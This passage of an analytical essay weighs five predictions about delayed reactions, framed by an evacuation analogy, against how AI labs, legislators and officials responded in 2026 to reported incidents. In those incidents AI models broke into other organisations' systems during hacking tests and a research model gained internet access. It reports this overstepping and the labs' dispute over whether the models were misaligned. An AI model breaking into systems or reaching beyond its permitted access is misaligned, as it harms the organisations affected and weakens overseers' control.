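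OpenAI then made its pauses more formal. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, August 2026). It also delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra. On 26 August it called the incident a "warning shot", and about a week later it released Astra. By 9 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

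Amodei called for a slowdown that month. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). From 20 September to 1 October OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes this second pause. In November Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit.

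### The five predictions

Anyone choosing this sequence as a test in December 2026 already knows how it turned out, and so much happened that summer that almost any loosely worded prediction would match something. Much of the record is also companies' accounts of their own conduct, and a company that found a break-in and kept quiet would not appear in it. A match below therefore means that events went the expected way, but other explanations might predict the same events.

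The first prediction, that people would talk a lot before acting, was wrong about the companies closest to the events. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests before it had confirmed a single break-in. The company could stop the tests itself without losing much, and its staff could read the transcripts, so they were in much the same position as a floor warden who could see flames. The prediction held for people further away. Legislators and employees issued statements, and about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure came the Alabama subpoena, which demanded information but did not restrict any model. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published on 3 September, still called the behaviour "a warning shot to us all".

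Officials don't always talk before acting, though. Fortune (2026) reports that before the July letter, export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models because of what it could do. Officials had powers suited to those cases, but no obvious equivalent for a model that had misbehaved in a private test.

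A stricter form of the prediction was that a binding step would take longer after the more ambiguous of two equally serious incidents. This can't be tested here. The Hugging Face break-in was less ambiguous than Google's incidents and drew a subpoena fairly quickly, but it was also much more serious, and the public heard about Google's incidents two months later.

It is also impossible to test whether reassurance made people outside the companies drop plans to act, because everybody heard the same explanations, which leaves no comparison group. The few signs suggest it did not. State legislators issued their statement a month after Anthropic and Meta had blamed a faulty set-up, and the inquiries went ahead. However, a legislator who quietly abandoned a bill would leave no trace. The closest parallel to people turning back on the stairs happened inside OpenAI in July, when the security team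 repaired the damaged service and restarted the tests. The repair seems to have reassured them much as an announcement would have.

In one case, a few early movers did bring others along, as predicted. Anthropic says it started its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, and the news then reached the other companies through Irregular. This looks more like people in the towers learning something from a colleague than like people feeling free to leave because someone else had. If seeing others go public had been enough, Google would probably have done so in August, when three competitors already had.

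The executives' support for Amodei's call is much weaker evidence that people followed one another. Altman had spoken publicly about pacing in July, so he did not need Amodei to persuade him in September. The letter cannot show it either, because most of its signatures appeared at once, and any influence among colleagues had happened earlier and in private.

The fourth prediction, that past alarms would make some people more worried and others less, cannot be tested without a survey that questions the same people twice. Anecdotes point in both directions. Anthropic said the incidents had changed its view of how much harm some familiar faults could do. It had described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier reports on its models, but had never run a test like the ones that went wrong. The software developer Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during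 testing*, introduced the third company's disclosure with "Stop me if you've heard this one before". Willison was joking and had been paying attention, but less attentive readers might have stopped listening by then.

The last prediction is that most who respond do so fairly soon and a few take much longer. The only usable dates for testing it are those on which companies went public. Anthropic did so 9 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Meta 15 days after and Google 59 days after. The median is 15 days and the mean about 28, the same lopsided pattern as in the North Tower. But three companies are too few to test a prediction about a distribution, and Google's figure depends on when a newspaper found the story. The prediction was also about safeguards, which a company can adopt without announcing its incident, and an announcement doesn't mean that it adopted any.

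### Waiting for reasons other than doubt

Anthropic's review resembles the checking that people did in the towers, because the company wanted to know something specific, whether its models had done what OpenAI's had, and acted once it knew. Within a week of finding out, it had told the people affected and published its findings. Meta was also still investigating in August, which may explain some of its silence.

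Confirmation-seeking does not explain the slowness to slow down AI development. Pachocki already had information about the danger, and OpenAI released Astra within days of his warning. The employees' letter blames "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries not to slow down alone. Axios reports that about 40 per cent of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that US companies and officials fear losing their lead to China. More evidence that the models are dangerous would not remove any of these pressures.

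OpenAI's pauses count against the strongest version of this argument, that no company can stop by itself. It stopped some of its training for two weeks in August and its most capable models for eleven days from 20 September, without waiting for anyone else. But both pauses were short, and it is hard to judge from eleven days whether a company could sustain a six-month pause.

The law delayed some disclosures and made others unnecessary. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had broken into. Google thought it had no need to publish anything, and by September any company that did publish had to consider that investigators would read it. State officials and the Federal Trade Commission had to rely on existing powers for their inquiries, because the United States had no general law on such tests. These legal factors applied whether or not the people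 involved felt in danger.

Even people who accepted the same facts disagreed about how to respond. The Decoder found that the letter's signatories did not agree with one another. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asked for ways to coordinate later, not for a change of pace now. In its statement of support, OpenAI said only that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". A person could therefore sign in July and oppose a pause in September without having changed their mind.

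Further checking could settle some of these disagreements. Google and Anthropic used the same testing company and had similar incidents, but Google said its model was not misaligned, while Anthropic eventually said its models were. Anthropic at first held a view close to Google's and abandoned it after running experiments that Google could also run on Gemini. Evidence about what the models did in May would not answer Sacks's objection, which was about who would gain from Amodei's law.
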